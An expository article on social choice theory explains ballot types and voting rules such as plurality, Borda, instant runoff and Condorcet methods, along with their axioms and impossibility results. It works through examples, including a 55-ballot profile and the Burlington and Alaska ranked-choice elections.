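# Social choice theory and computational social choice: methods for combining the preferences of several people

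## The parts of a collective choice problem

Social choice theory is the study of methods for combining the preferences, welfare or judgements of several people into one decision or ranking. Economists, political scientists, philosophers and mathematicians developed most of it after 1950. Computer scientists have since added a branch, computational social choice, which studies how quickly a machine can carry out these methods and how badly the methods can go wrong. Elections are the standard example, but the theory applies to any agent that has to act on behalf of several people or bodies who disagree, such as a trustee with several beneficiaries or software with more than one user. These people or bodies are called principals (in an election, the voters), and the things the agent can choose are called options (in an election, the candidates).

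*Computational Social Choice* (Brandt, Conitzer and Endriss, 2012) gives an example in which someone has to order a single drink for nine people at lunch. Four Dutch guests prefer milk to wine to beer, three Germans prefer beer to wine to milk, and two French guests prefer wine to beer to milk. Milk has the most first places. But wine beats each of the other drinks in a head-to-head vote, six to three against beer and five to four against milk. A third method is to eliminate the drink with the fewest first places, which is wine. The two French votes then pass to beer, which beats milk five to four. All three procedures are sensible, but each selects a different drink from the same rankings, so "what the group wants" has no definite meaning here until somebody picks a way of combining them.

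### What goes in

A model of a collective choice problem has four parts: voters, alternatives, ballots and a method for choosing a winner from the ballots (Malkevitch, 2003, *Elections Tidbit*). The theory mostly takes the voters and alternatives as given and starts by modelling the ballots, although who counts as a voter can be the most contested question.

A ballot marked with a single cross records only the principal's first choice. *Making Voting Equitable* (Malkevitch, 2022) contrasts it with several kinds of ballot that record more. On an ordinal ballot, the principal ranks the options from best to worst. Ordinal information shows which options a principal prefers to which others, but not how strongly. A cardinal ballot also records the strength of preferences, for instance by giving each principal 100 points to divide among the options. Someone who gives three options 90, 6 and 4 points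 has the same ranking as someone who gives them 36, 33 and 31, and only the points show that the first person has a clear favourite. On an approval ballot, the principal marks every acceptable option without ranking them.

Economists usually write cardinal preferences as a utility function, which assigns a number to each option. For a finite list of options, numbers that reproduce a ranking exist exactly when the ranking is complete (it covers every pair of options) and transitive (whoever ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, ranks x at least as high as z). The numbers can also represent information that the ranking lacks, such as attitudes to gambles between options. But one person's numbers are hard to compare with another's. Giving everyone the same 100 points doesn't solve this, because it assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. Kenneth Arrow, the American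 economist who founded the modern theory, held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", and Brandt and colleagues say that most abstract social choice theory uses rankings alone because such comparisons are controversial.

A majority vote based only on rankings can pick the option with less total welfare. Suppose five people would each gain one unit of welfare if x were chosen over y, and four would each gain three units if y were chosen over x. The majority picks x, which leaves the group seven units worse off than y would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* reports a result by Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey (2010) that a weighted majority vote between two options maximises total utility if each person's weight is proportional to their stake. An agent needs to know the stakes to use this result, and rankings don't reveal them.

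Some inputs are yes/no judgements rather than preferences. For example, each judge on a court might have to decide whether there was a contract, whether the defendant broke it, and whether the defendant therefore owes damages. These questions are logically connected, so the court needs a consistent set of answers, and taking a majority vote on each question may not produce one. Judgements can also be mistaken, unlike a preference for wine over milk.

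Voters often rank fewer candidates than the theory assumes. *Comparative Analysis of Counting Methods Using Documented Ranked Preference Elections* (Calia, Conigliari and colleagues, 2023) examined 430 sets of ballots from single-seat elections where voters could rank the candidates, and found that 41.8% of voters named only a first choice and 26.4% filled in the whole ballot. An agent combining incomplete ballots has to decide what a missing rank means before it can apply most of the rules in the literature.

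### What comes out

A profile lists everyone's reported preferences, with one entry per principal. A voting rule, often called a social choice function, maps each profile to a winning option or a set of tied winners. A social welfare function maps each profile to a collective ranking of all the options, usually with ties allowed. Despite the name, a social welfare function in this sense need not measure anybody's welfare. If A is the set of options, L(A) the set of strict rankings of A, and n the number of principals, then a profile is a member of L(A)ⁿ, and a voting rule maps each profile to a non-empty subset of A.

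Most decisions don't need a full ranking. It helps when the top option might fall through, or when the ranking is itself the product, as when a website merges the results of several search engines. The output can also be a lottery, which is a probability distribution over the options from which the agent draws one. Or it can be a set of options that all take effect together, such as a committee or a budget. This differs from a set of tied winners, from which somebody still has to pick one.

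A rule in this sense is a table that gives a result for every possible profile. It needn't have a rationale or even a short description, so the number of possible rules is enormous. Three people voting on two options can produce eight profiles, and a rule can assign x, y or a tie to each, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 rules. If the same three people rank three options, the number of rules that always name a single winner has 104 digits.

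### Conditions on a rule

There are too many possible rules to examine one at a time, so theorists use the axiomatic method, in which they write down conditions that a good rule should meet and then work out which rules meet all of them. A result showing that exactly one rule does is called a characterisation theorem, and a result showing that none does is called an impossibility theorem. Four conditions are used very often.

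Anonymity means that the result stays the same if two principals swap ballots. A chair's casting vote violates anonymity, and so does any scheme that gives some principals more weight than others. Neutrality applies the same idea to the options, so if x and y trade places on every ballot, they also trade places in the result. Breaking ties alphabetically violates neutrality. So does requiring a two-thirds majority to change the status quo, though people often have good reasons for such rules, like the presumption of innocence in a jury trial.

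The Pareto condition, also called unanimity, requires that if every principal prefers x to y, a social welfare function ranks x above y and a voting rule does not choose y. Monotonicity requires that if x wins, and some principals then move x up their ballots without changing the order of the other options, x still wins. The American Mathematical Society's *Voting and Elections* points out that run-off elections can violate monotonicity, so a candidate can lose by gaining support.

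Even conditions as weak as anonymity and neutrality can prevent a rule from always picking a single option. Suppose two principals prefer different options, x and y. If the rule picks x, neutrality requires it to pick y when the options' names are swapped. But the swap only exchanges the two principals' ballots, so anonymity requires the result to stay the same. The rule must therefore declare a tie, and an agent that has to do one thing needs a way to break it. Malkevitch considers a chairperson, which gives up anonymity; a fixed order of the options, which gives up neutrality; and a coin toss, which preserves the symmetry by making the output a lottery.

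The best-known positive result is Kenneth May's 1952 theorem for choices between two options. It shows that majority rule is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness on every possible profile. Positive responsiveness is a stronger form of monotonicity, under which extra votes for an option never hurt it and are enough to break a tie in its favour. Suppose that six of nine principals vote for x and three for y, and that a rule satisfying these conditions does not make x the outright winner. If x and y are swapped on every ballot, neutrality reverses the result, so x wins or ties with only three votes. If three of y's six supporters then switch to x, x must win outright by positive responsiveness. But x now has six votes again, so by anonymity the result must be the same as at the start, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for any majority.

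If we require only plain monotonicity, other rules also satisfy the conditions, such as one that declares a tie unless an option has two thirds of the vote. The case for majority rule therefore depends on exactly how responsive a rule should be, and someone who thinks narrow majorities shouldn't settle important matters can object on principle to the stronger requirement. The theorem also covers only two options, and most of the difficulty in the subject arises when there are three or more.

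### From Borda to the computer scientists

People ran into that difficulty long before anyone had a theory of it. *Introduction to Computational Social Choice*, by Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues, begins its history with a letter that the Roman senator Pliny the Younger wrote in 105 AD. The senate had to choose between acquitting some prisoners, banishing them and putting them to death. Acquittal had the most supporters but not a majority. A senator who favoured harsh punishment withdrew the death penalty from consideration, and its supporters went over to banishment, which then beat acquittal easily even though no senator had changed his view of the prisoners.

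The medieval Catalan philosopher Ramon Llull proposed deciding elections by contests between pairs of candidates. In 1770 the French engineer Jean-Charles de Borda proposed giving each candidate a point for every rival ranked below them on each ballot. The Marquis de Condorcet began a lasting argument by objecting that this method can reject a candidate who would beat every rival one-on-one. He defended pairwise majority voting, though he also found that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, rediscovered much of this in the nineteenth century, and the Scottish economist Duncan Black brought the work of Borda, Condorcet and Dodgson to the attention of modern researchers.

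Earlier authors proposed particular rules and looked for faults in each other's. In his doctoral thesis, published in 1951, Arrow asked instead what any possible rule could achieve. He proved that with three or more options, no social welfare function meets a short list of conditions that look mild. The political scientist William Riker read the theorem as a proof that populist democracy is impossible. The economist Amartya Sen concluded instead that rankings alone contain too little information, at least for a planner who is judging social welfare and not just counting votes. Sen's reading has held up better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people in the field have moved on from the early pessimism and now study which conditions to give up in order to keep others.

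Classical social choice theorists paid little attention to whether anyone could work out the result in practice. In the late 1980s John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick showed that finding the winner is computationally intractable for some voting rules. They also suggested that the same kind of difficulty might be useful if it stopped voters from working out how to manipulate the result. Many computer scientists took up this work after 2000, partly because they wanted groups of software agents to make joint decisions. The name "computational social choice" dates from a 2006 workshop in Amsterdam.

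Two large reference works cover the field. Arrow, Sen and Suzumura's *Handbook of Social Choice and Welfare* (2002) covers the classical theory. Its first volume opens with Arrow's theorem and ways around it, includes a survey of voting procedures by Brams and Fishburn (2002), and closes with welfare, justice and poverty, which again involve interpersonal comparisons. The second volume (2011) includes chapters on fair allocation and strategic voting. About half of the *Handbook of Computational Social Choice* (2016), edited by Brandt and colleagues, is about voting. The rest covers dividing goods fairly, forming coalitions (including matching junior doctors to hospitals), and various other topics, including combining judgements. Choice by lottery did not yet have its own chapter.

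### Fifty-five ballots

In one profile useful for comparing rules, 55 principals rank five options, and only six of the 120 possible rankings occur. Malkevitch posed it as a puzzle on a course page, *Who Should Win This Election* (1999), and worked through it at length in *Making Voting Equitable*. Each row shows the number of principals in a group, followed by the ranking they share.

| Size of group | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
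|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 principals | A | D | E | C | B |
| 12 principals | B | E | D | C | A |
| 10 principals | C | B | E | D | A |
| 9 principals | D | C | E | B | A |
| 4 principals | E | B | D | C | A |
| 2 principals | E | C | D | B | A |

Most real electorates are much less divided. Calia and colleagues ran five counting methods on 521 single-winner elections, and all five picked the same winner in 85.4% of them. That figure probably understates how much the choice of method matters, since some of the contests were barely competitive and a ballot with one name on it can't make the methods differ. The study's figures imply that all five methods agreed in only about two thirds of the 69 elections from trade unions and similar bodies, which had fewer voters.

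The conditions don't determine a choice here. The Pareto condition rules out nothing, because there is no pair of options that all 55 principals rank in the same order. A has 50% more first places than the runner-up, but 37 principals rank it last. E has only six first places, though nobody ranks it below third. D is the first or second choice of 27 principals, one short of a majority. Readers may want to decide which option the agent should choose, and why, before counting the ballots by any particular method.

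## Rules that count points or eliminate options

The simplest rule to apply to Malkevitch's 55 ballots is plurality, which picks the option with the most first places. A wins with 18, followed by B with 12, C with 10, D with 9 and E with 6. But plurality ignores how voters rank the options below first place, and A would lose a two-way vote against any other option by 37 to 18.

### Scoring rules

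Plurality is a scoring rule, and most scoring rules also give points for lower places. Brandt and colleagues define such a rule by a list of scores, s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ sₘ with s₁ > sₘ, where m is the number of options. An option earns sᵢ points each time somebody ranks it in position i, and the option with the most points wins. For five options, plurality uses the list (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Anti-plurality uses (1, 1, 1, 1, 0), so it picks the option with the fewest last places. C, D and E tie under this rule because nobody ranks any of them last.

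Borda's method from 1770, now called the Borda count, gives an option 4 points for each first place, 3 for each second, 2 for each third, 1 for each fourth and 0 for each fifth. D gets 36 points from nine first places, 54 from 18 second places, 36 from 18 third places and 10 from ten fourth places, for a total of 136. E has 134, C 107, B 101 and A 72, so D wins narrowly. Since the scores are evenly spaced, the Borda winner is always the option with the best average position. Even spacing also means that the step from first to second counts the same as the step from fourth to fifth, although a ranking doesn't show how large either step is. Principals can also exploit the method by ranking a strong rival to their favorite last.

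### Elimination rules

A two-round runoff keeps the two options with the most first places and holds a majority vote between them. Here A and B advance, and B wins 37 to 18.

Instant-runoff voting, which Americans usually call ranked-choice voting, eliminates the option with the fewest first places in each round. Each of its ballots then goes to the remaining option ranked highest on that ballot. The count stops when one option has a majority of the remaining ballots.

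| Round | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 18 | 16 | 12 | 9 | out |
| 3 | 18 | 16 | 21 | out | out |
| 4 | 18 | out | 37 | out | out |

C wins, although it started in third place. D, the Borda winner, is the second option eliminated, because the rule counts only voters' current first choices, and most of D's support comes from voters who rank it just below that.

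The American psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed removing the option with the most last places instead. As the American Mathematical Society points out, that version picks E. A, B and C drop out in turn, and E beats D by 28 to 27. So five rules, each easy to defend, pick five different winners from the same ballots. (E is also the only option that beats every rival head to head.)

### Approvals and grades

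Some rules need ballots that aren't rankings. Under approval voting, the option with the most approvals wins. The 55 rankings don't determine the winner, because they don't show where each principal would stop approving. If everybody approved only their first choice, A would win. If everybody approved two options, D would win with 27 approvals, and if everybody approved three, E would win with all 55. Principals also have to guess which options are close to winning, since approving a second choice helps defeat the worst option but can also defeat the favourite.

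Under score voting, each voter grades every option on a numerical scale, and the option with the highest total wins. Majority judgement, developed by Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, instead picks the option with the highest median grade, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* explains. Suppose five voters give x grades of 4, 3, 3, 0 and 0, and give y grades of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 4. Option y wins under score voting, by 12 points to 10, but x wins under majority judgement because its median grade is 3 and y's is 2.

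The median limits what anyone can gain by exaggerating, since raising a 3 to a 4 leaves x's median unchanged. But it discards much of the information about strength of preference, which was the reason for collecting grades. Both rules assume that a 3 means roughly the same thing from every principal.

### Merging two groups

If two branches of an organisation vote separately and both choose x, it would be odd for x to lose when they pool their ballots. A voting rule satisfies reinforcement if, whenever two separate groups have some winners in common, exactly those options win the pooled vote. Every scoring rule satisfies this condition because the groups' points are added together, so an option with the highest total in each group also has the highest total overall.

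The mathematician H. Peyton Young proved in 1975 that, if the supply of potential voters is infinite, an anonymous, neutral and continuous voting rule satisfies reinforcement if and only if it is a scoring rule (*Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, 2024). Continuity means that a small number of people "cannot completely override the decision" of a large enough group (*Voting with Partial Orders*, 2024). Without the continuity condition, composite rules also qualify, such as plurality with ties broken by Borda scores.

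The proof is geometric. The result of an anonymous rule depends only on how many people submitted each possible ranking, so we can treat a profile as a point whose coordinates are those numbers. Reinforcement means that adding two points at which x wins gives another point at which x wins, so these points fill a convex region. A flat boundary must then separate the region where x wins from the region where y wins, and a weighted sum of a profile's coordinates determines which side it falls on. By neutrality, the weights depend only on the positions of the options on each ballot, so they are scores.

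Young's theorem doesn't determine which scores to use. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026) sets out an earlier result of his, that Borda is the only rule that satisfies neutrality, reinforcement, faithfulness (with one voter, that voter's favourite wins) and cancellation (if every pair of options is tied in a majority vote, all the options tie). Cancellation is the most debatable of these conditions. If one person ranks x, y, z and another ranks z, y, x, every pair is tied, so cancellation requires a three-way tie. Someone who thinks y is the obvious compromise should reject cancellation and therefore this argument for Borda.

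Elimination rules fail reinforcement because two groups can eliminate different options. In one example, there are two groups of 13 people. In the first group, four people rank x first, three rank y first and x second, and six rank z first. Under instant runoff, y drops out and x beats z by 7 to 6. The second group is the same with y and z swapped, so z drops out and x beats y by 7 to 6. The pooled ballots have nine first places for y, nine for z and only eight for x, so x drops out in the first round.

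McCune and Wilson (2025), in *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox*, looked for such splits in 416 real elections from the United States, Scotland and the American Psychological Association, after reducing each to its last three candidates. In 103 of them (24.8%), the ballots could be divided in two so that a losing candidate won both parts. Among the 274 without a majority winner at that stage, the rate was 37.6%. These figures allow any division, however contrived. When McCune and Wilson kept each precinct's ballots together, they found only nine cases in 304 elections. A more practical consequence is that instant runoff requires officials to bring the full rankings together before they can find the winner, whereas under a scoring rule each precinct can report its totals.

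### Spoilers and clones

A spoiler is a losing option whose removal would change the winner. On the 55 ballots, plurality, the two-round runoff, instant runoff and Borda all have one. Under plurality, removing C gives B ten more ballots, and B overtakes A. In the two-round runoff, removing D puts C in the final instead of B, and C wins. Under instant runoff, removing A makes D the winner. Under Borda, removing C makes E the winner, by 98 points to D's 93. An agent using any of these rules therefore needs to consider who chose the options.

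Clones are options that everyone ranks next to each other, such as two drafts of the same proposal. Adding a clone of an option usually hurts that option under plurality, because it splits the vote, but can help it under Borda. Suppose three people prefer x to y and two prefer y to x, so x wins. Then somebody adds y′, a slightly worse version of y that everyone ranks immediately below it. The Borda scores are now 6 for x, 7 for y and 2 for y′, so y wins, although nobody has changed their mind about x and y.

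Ties aside, instant runoff is immune to this. When one clone is eliminated, its ballots pass to the other, which keeps the group's combined support. That is an advantage wherever people can easily add options.

Alaska's 2026 Senate race had something close to a clone. *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election* (Percival, 2026) describes how a retired teacher called Daniel J. Sullivan Jr. ended up on the ballot with the sitting senator, Dan S. Sullivan. A voter who confused the two might have marked the wrong one. Under plurality, the senator would lose that vote, but under Alaska's rules it passes to him if the voter ranked both Sullivans and the teacher is eliminated. In the unfinished count of November 13, the Democrat Mary Peltola had 49.84% of first choices and the senator 46.09%, so a few thousand such ballots could have mattered. In the same election, Alaskans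 voted by about 53.5% to 46.5% to keep ranked-choice voting.

### Losing by gaining support

Instant runoff also violates monotonicity. Consider 17 principals choosing between three options.

| Size of group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 principals | x | y | z |
| 5 principals | z | x | y |
| 4 principals | y | z | x |
| 2 principals | y | x | z |

x and y have six first places each and z has five. z drops out, its ballots pass to x, and x beats y by 11 to 6. Now suppose the two principals in the bottom row come to like x best and move it above y. x has eight first places, z has five and y has four. This time y drops out, its ballots pass to z, and z beats x by 9 to 8. z would have won a two-way vote against x all along. The extra support for x removed y, the option that had been keeping z out of the final.

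A related failure is the no-show paradox, in which a group of voters would have got a result they prefer by staying at home.

In the 2009 race for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, the last three candidates were the Republican Kurt Wright, the Progressive Bob Kiss and the Democrat Andy Montroll. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) reports that Wright had 3,297 votes at that stage, Kiss 2,982 and Montroll 2,554. Montroll was eliminated, and Kiss beat Wright. But voters preferred Montroll to Kiss by 4,067 to 3,477, and Montroll would have beaten Wright by even more. Wright was therefore a spoiler, since Montroll would have won without him in the race. Kiss could also have lost by gaining support. If 750 of Wright's supporters had ranked Kiss first instead, Wright would have been eliminated and Kiss would have lost to Montroll.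 The city repealed ranked-choice voting the next year by 52% to 48%, though a scandal had made Kiss unpopular by then. In 2023, voters restored it for mayoral elections.

Alaska's special election for the US House in August 2022 went much the same way. Graham-Squire and McCune (2022) analysed the ballots in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*. Peltola had 75,799 first choices, and two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich, had 58,973 and 53,810. Begich was eliminated, and Peltola beat Palin by 91,266 to 86,026. Yet Begich would have beaten Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451, and Palin by a much wider margin. If 6,000 people who voted only for Palin had instead ranked Peltola first and Palin second, Palin would have been eliminated and Peltola would have lost to Begich. The same would have happened if 6,000 people who ranked Palin first, Begich second and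 Peltola third had not voted, and those voters would have preferred that result.

A different voting method might not have changed the winner. In *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election*, Clelland (2023) estimated that under approval voting, Begich would have overtaken Peltola only if a little over a third of voters with a second choice had also approved that choice. In three-candidate council races in St. Louis, which uses approval voting, voters approved only 1.1 or 1.2 candidates on average, so Peltola would probably still have won. But Begich would almost certainly have won under STAR voting, in which voters score the candidates from 0 to 5 and the two with the highest totals go to a majority runoff on the same ballots.

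### How often instant runoff goes wrong

Graham-Squire and McCune collected 182 American ranked-choice elections from 2004 to 2022 in which no candidate won a first-round majority, and used a computer to search them for each kind of failure.

| Failure | Elections | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A candidate who beats every rival head to head loses | 2 | 1.1% |
| A losing candidate is a spoiler | 3 | 1.6% |
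| More support would make the winner lose | 3 | 1.6% |
| Less support would make a loser win | 2 | 1.1% |
| Some voters would gain by ranking fewer candidates or staying at home | 1 | 0.5% |
| Some voters would gain by putting a compromise candidate first | 7 | 3.8% |
| The winner ends with less than half of all ballots cast | 95 | about 52% |

Eight elections account for all the cases above the last row. The search could have missed some monotonicity and no-show failures, but including elections with a first-round majority, where these failures can't happen, would lower the rates further. The averages are less reassuring for close races between three strong candidates, like those in Burlington and Alaska where failures occurred.

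The last failure is common and happens when a ballot ranks none of the candidates still in the race. Some cities let voters rank only three candidates. The winner fell short of half in 57 of the 72 elections where such a limit prevented a full ranking, compared with 38 of the other 110. An agent with a manageable list of options can largely avoid this failure by asking for complete rankings.

Instant runoff cannot elect the option with the fewest first places. It also cannot elect an option that loses to every rival head to head, since that option would lose the last round. McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, tested weaker senses of "least popular" on the last three candidates in 325 Australian, 1,128 Scottish and 401 American elections. When they gave unranked candidates an average score, the candidate with the lowest Borda score won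 four of the Scottish elections and none of the others. When they filled in the incomplete ballots, the candidate with the most last places won 19 Australian, 101 Scottish and 11 American elections. The Scottish rate, about 9%, is probably high because most of those elections were for several seats, and McCune and Wilson recounted them as if for one.

Their simulations placed voters and candidates in a two-dimensional space of opinions and let 35% of voters name only one candidate. Instant runoff elected the candidate with the lowest total utility 0.5% of the time when opinions were spread evenly, but 21.2% of the time when voters clustered in sharply opposed camps. In such a divided electorate, a compromise candidate may be acceptable to nearly everyone yet be the first choice of few, and so be eliminated early. An agent whose principals are split into hostile camps therefore has more reason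 to avoid instant runoff than the record of public elections suggests.

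## Rules that compare options in pairs

When there are only two options, May's theorem is a strong argument for majority rule, since every other rule violates anonymity, neutrality or positive responsiveness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a welfare argument, the Rae-Taylor theorem. If everyone has the same amount at stake and is equally likely to favour either option, majority rule maximises each person's expected utility.

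The obvious way to extend majority rule to more than two options is to hold a separate majority vote on each pair. On Malkevitch's 55 ballots, E beats A by 37 to 18, B by 33 to 22, C by 36 to 19 and D by 28 to 27. An option that beats every other option is called a Condorcet winner. The remaining pairwise votes put D second, then C, B and A, so A, the plurality winner, comes last.

A rule is Condorcet-consistent if it elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. The main argument for such rules is that if an agent chose anything but E here, a majority of its principals would rather have had E. The main argument against them is that majority votes ignore how much people care. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) give an example in which 60% of voters rank x, y, z and 40% rank y, z, x. The Condorcet winner is x, but y wins the Borda count and may well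 be the better choice if the minority dislikes x intensely. In the surveys they studied, which covered 253 national elections, 93.4% of Borda winners were also Condorcet winners. A Condorcet winner can also have very few committed supporters. The Dutch party D66 was the Condorcet winner in 2010, when it came sixth with 7% of the vote.

### Majorities that form a cycle

Sometimes no option beats all the others. Suppose nine principals rank three options.

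| Size of group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 principals | x | y | z |
| 4 principals | y | z | x |
| 3 principals | z | x | y |

x beats y by 5 to 4, y beats z by 6 to 3, and z beats x by 7 to 2. The majority margins, meaning the votes for the winner of each pair minus the votes for the loser, are 1, 3 and 5. Everyone's own ranking is consistent, but each majority is made up of different people, so their preferences needn't fit together.

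Holding the votes one after another doesn't solve the problem, because whoever sets the order can choose the result. If the agent starts with x against y and matches the winner against z, z wins. If it starts with y against z, x wins, and if it starts with z against x, y wins.

### Five rules for breaking a cycle

Copeland's rule picks the option that wins the most pairwise contests. It elects a Condorcet winner if there is one, but here each option has one win, so all three tie. The agent could then draw lots or fall back on another rule. Duncan Black proposed using the Borda count when there is no Condorcet winner, but here y and z tie on 10 points.

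Copeland's rule ignores the size of the margins. Minimax uses them, and picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest. For example, if x loses to z by 5 votes, z loses to y by 3, and y loses to x by 1, then y wins. The minimax winner is the option that would need the fewest extra supporters to become a Condorcet winner.

Ranked pairs, a rule proposed by the American economist Nicolaus Tideman, goes through the pairwise results from the largest margin to the smallest. It keeps each result unless it would form a cycle with those already kept. If the results in that order are z over x, y over z, and x over y, the rule keeps the first two and discards the third. The final ranking is y, z, x.

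Markus Schulze's rule, also called beat path, compares chains of victories. A chain is as strong as the smallest margin in it, and one option ranks above another if its strongest chain to the other is stronger than the strongest chain in the opposite direction. The chain from y through z to x has margins of 3 and 5, so its strength is 3. The strongest chain from x to y is the direct win by 1, so y ranks above x. The same method puts y above z.

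The Kemeny rule considers every possible ranking of the options and counts how many of the principals' pairwise preferences agree with it. With nine principals and three pairs, there are 27 preferences to match. The ranking y, z, x agrees with 6 + 7 + 4 = 17 of them. The next best, z, x, y, agrees with 15. So y wins again, although the search gets much harder as the list of options grows. (Kemeny's ranking also has a statistical interpretation, as an estimate of a true order that voters see imperfectly.)

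All the rules that discard the weakest majority choose y, and there is a good reason to agree with them. If a Condorcet-consistent rule chose x or z, additional voters who rank that option first could make it lose, but this can't happen with y. Suppose the rule picked z from the nine ballots, and two more people then arrived who rank z, y, x. Now y would beat both x and z by 6 to 5, so the rule would have to switch to y. If the rule had picked x instead, four newcomers with the ranking x, z, y would make z the Condorcet winner, and the rule would have to switch to z.

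The underlying condition, called positive involvement, is that adding a voter who ranks the winner first should not make it lose. Holliday and Pacuit (2023) turned the argument into a theorem in *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives*. They take May's conditions, with a weakened form of positive responsiveness, and add positive involvement and a condition about spoilers. They also assume that a winner still wins if every ballot is doubled, or if one ballot for each possible ranking is added. With three options, any rule that meets all these conditions must choose from the minimax winners. Someone who accepts May's argument for majority rule therefore need not assume much more to get an answer for three options.

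### Where the rules part ways

With three options, Kemeny, ranked pairs and Schulze always choose from the minimax winners. With four or more they can disagree, and minimax can then elect an option that loses to every rival, which is a serious fault. Suppose three principals rank x, y, z, three rank y, z, x and three rank z, x, y. Now add an option w, which four of the nine put first and the other five put last. w loses to each of the others by 5 to 4. But each of x, y and z loses to one of the other two by 6 to 3, so w has the smallest worst defeat and minimax elects it.

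The example also shows that minimax is vulnerable to clones. Everyone ranks x, y and z next to each other, and if they were a single option, that option would beat w.

Adding clones can also change the Kemeny winner. If three copies of x are added to the first cycle, and everybody ranks them directly below the original, a ranking with y on top contradicts the majorities for the four versions of x over y, whose margins add up to 4. Ranking z first, then the versions of x, then y contradicts only the majority for y over z, which has a margin of 3. The Kemeny winner therefore changes from y to z, although nobody has changed their ranking of the original options and x wins neither before nor after the copies are added. Ranked pairs and Schulze still choose y.

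Spoilers are harder to judge. Whatever a rule picks from a three-way cycle, another option beats it and would win if the third withdrew. In the nine-ballot example, x would beat y if z dropped out. Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Split Cycle*, argue that a rule shouldn't try to prevent this, because voters' preference for z over x by a wide margin is a good reason for x to lose. They object only when an option loses because of a losing rival that it beats head to head, as happened to Montroll in Burlington.

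Holliday and Pacuit's own rule, Split Cycle, finds the results with the smallest margin in each cycle and discards them all at once. An option wins if it loses none of the remaining comparisons. The table compares the rules for any number of options.

| Rule | Immune to clones | Never elects an option that loses to every rival | Satisfies positive involvement | Prevents spoilers of the Burlington kind |
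|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ranked pairs | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Schulze | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kemeny | No | Yes | No | No |
| Split Cycle | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Split Cycle has the best row in the table, but it sometimes leaves several winners even when no two margins are equal. Holliday and Pacuit cite a proof that, with four options, no Condorcet-consistent rule that depends only on the order of the margins by size can have the properties in the third and fourth columns and also name a single winner whenever all the margins differ. An agent that has to choose one option would need a tiebreaker, which might bring back some of the faults.

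No Condorcet-consistent voting rule satisfies reinforcement, the condition on pooled ballots that all scoring rules meet. The Kemeny rule, however, satisfies the equivalent condition for whole rankings. Because its scores are sums over voters, a ranking that is best for each of two groups is also best for both together. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024) credits Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick with proving in 1978 that Kemeny is the only neutral ranking rule that satisfies both reinforcement and a version of Condorcet's principle. Under that version, if a majority prefers x to y, the collective ranking never places y immediately above x.

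*Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (2022) presents another characterisation, given by Young in 1988. It replaces Condorcet's principle with anonymity, unanimity, and independence at the top and at the bottom. The last two mean that deleting the first or last option of the collective ranking leaves the order of the rest unchanged. This is useful for an agent whose preferred option might become unavailable, since it can move to the next option without another count. Deleting an option from the middle can change the order, as deleting z does in the nine-ballot cycle.

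### Voters who do better by staying at home

Positive involvement protects only people whose favourite is winning. A stronger condition, participation, requires that nobody get a worse result by voting than by not voting. Scoring rules such as Borda satisfy it if they break ties in a fixed order, because a ballot never gives more points to an option than to one ranked above it. The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with four or more options and at least 25 voters, no Condorcet-consistent rule that always names a single winner satisfies participation.

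Six ballots are enough to show the problem for minimax.

| Size of group | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 principals | y | w | x | z |
| 2 principals | x | z | y | w |
| 1 principal | z | y | w | x |
| 1 principal | w | x | z | y |

The worst defeats of x and y are by 2, and those of w and z are by 4, so x and y tie. Suppose the tiebreaker favours x, and a seventh person joins who ranks the options w, x, y, z. This increases w's margin over x to 3 and cuts z's margin over y to 1, so y wins outright. The new voter prefers x to y, and so would have done better by not voting. If the tiebreaker favours y instead, a new voter with the ranking z, y, x, w makes x win and would also have done better by not voting, so no way of breaking ties can avoid both problems.

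Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, worked out how many voters the general result needs. They translated the question into a logical formula and gave it to a SAT solver, a program that checks whether any assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes it true. A direct translation would have needed more than 400 billion variables for seven voters, so they first looked only at rules that depend on the majority margins. They used the solver's output to find a proof that people can check, which covers all Condorcet-consistent rules and needs only 12 voters.

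For four options and up to 11 voters, the solver found a Condorcet-consistent rule that satisfies participation. Its choices are compatible with minimax in 99.8% of cases. A small committee could therefore use a rule with both properties, but only one that a computer built case by case. Familiar rules fail participation with fewer voters, minimax at seven and Kemeny at four. With three options, the two properties are compatible because minimax with alphabetical tie-breaking satisfies participation.

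This matters more if principals can choose to stay away. But even if they can't, the theorem means that when an agent using a Condorcet-consistent rule learns one more person's honest preferences, it can switch to an option that person likes less, which would be hard to explain to them.

### How often there is no Condorcet winner

In public elections, a Condorcet winner almost always exists. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, examined four collections of ranked ballots.

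| Contests | Number | With a Condorcet winner | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ranked-choice elections | 538 | 536 | 99.63% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 1,056 | 98.69% |
| Australian elections | 328 | 328 | 100% |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 16,425 | 73.62% |

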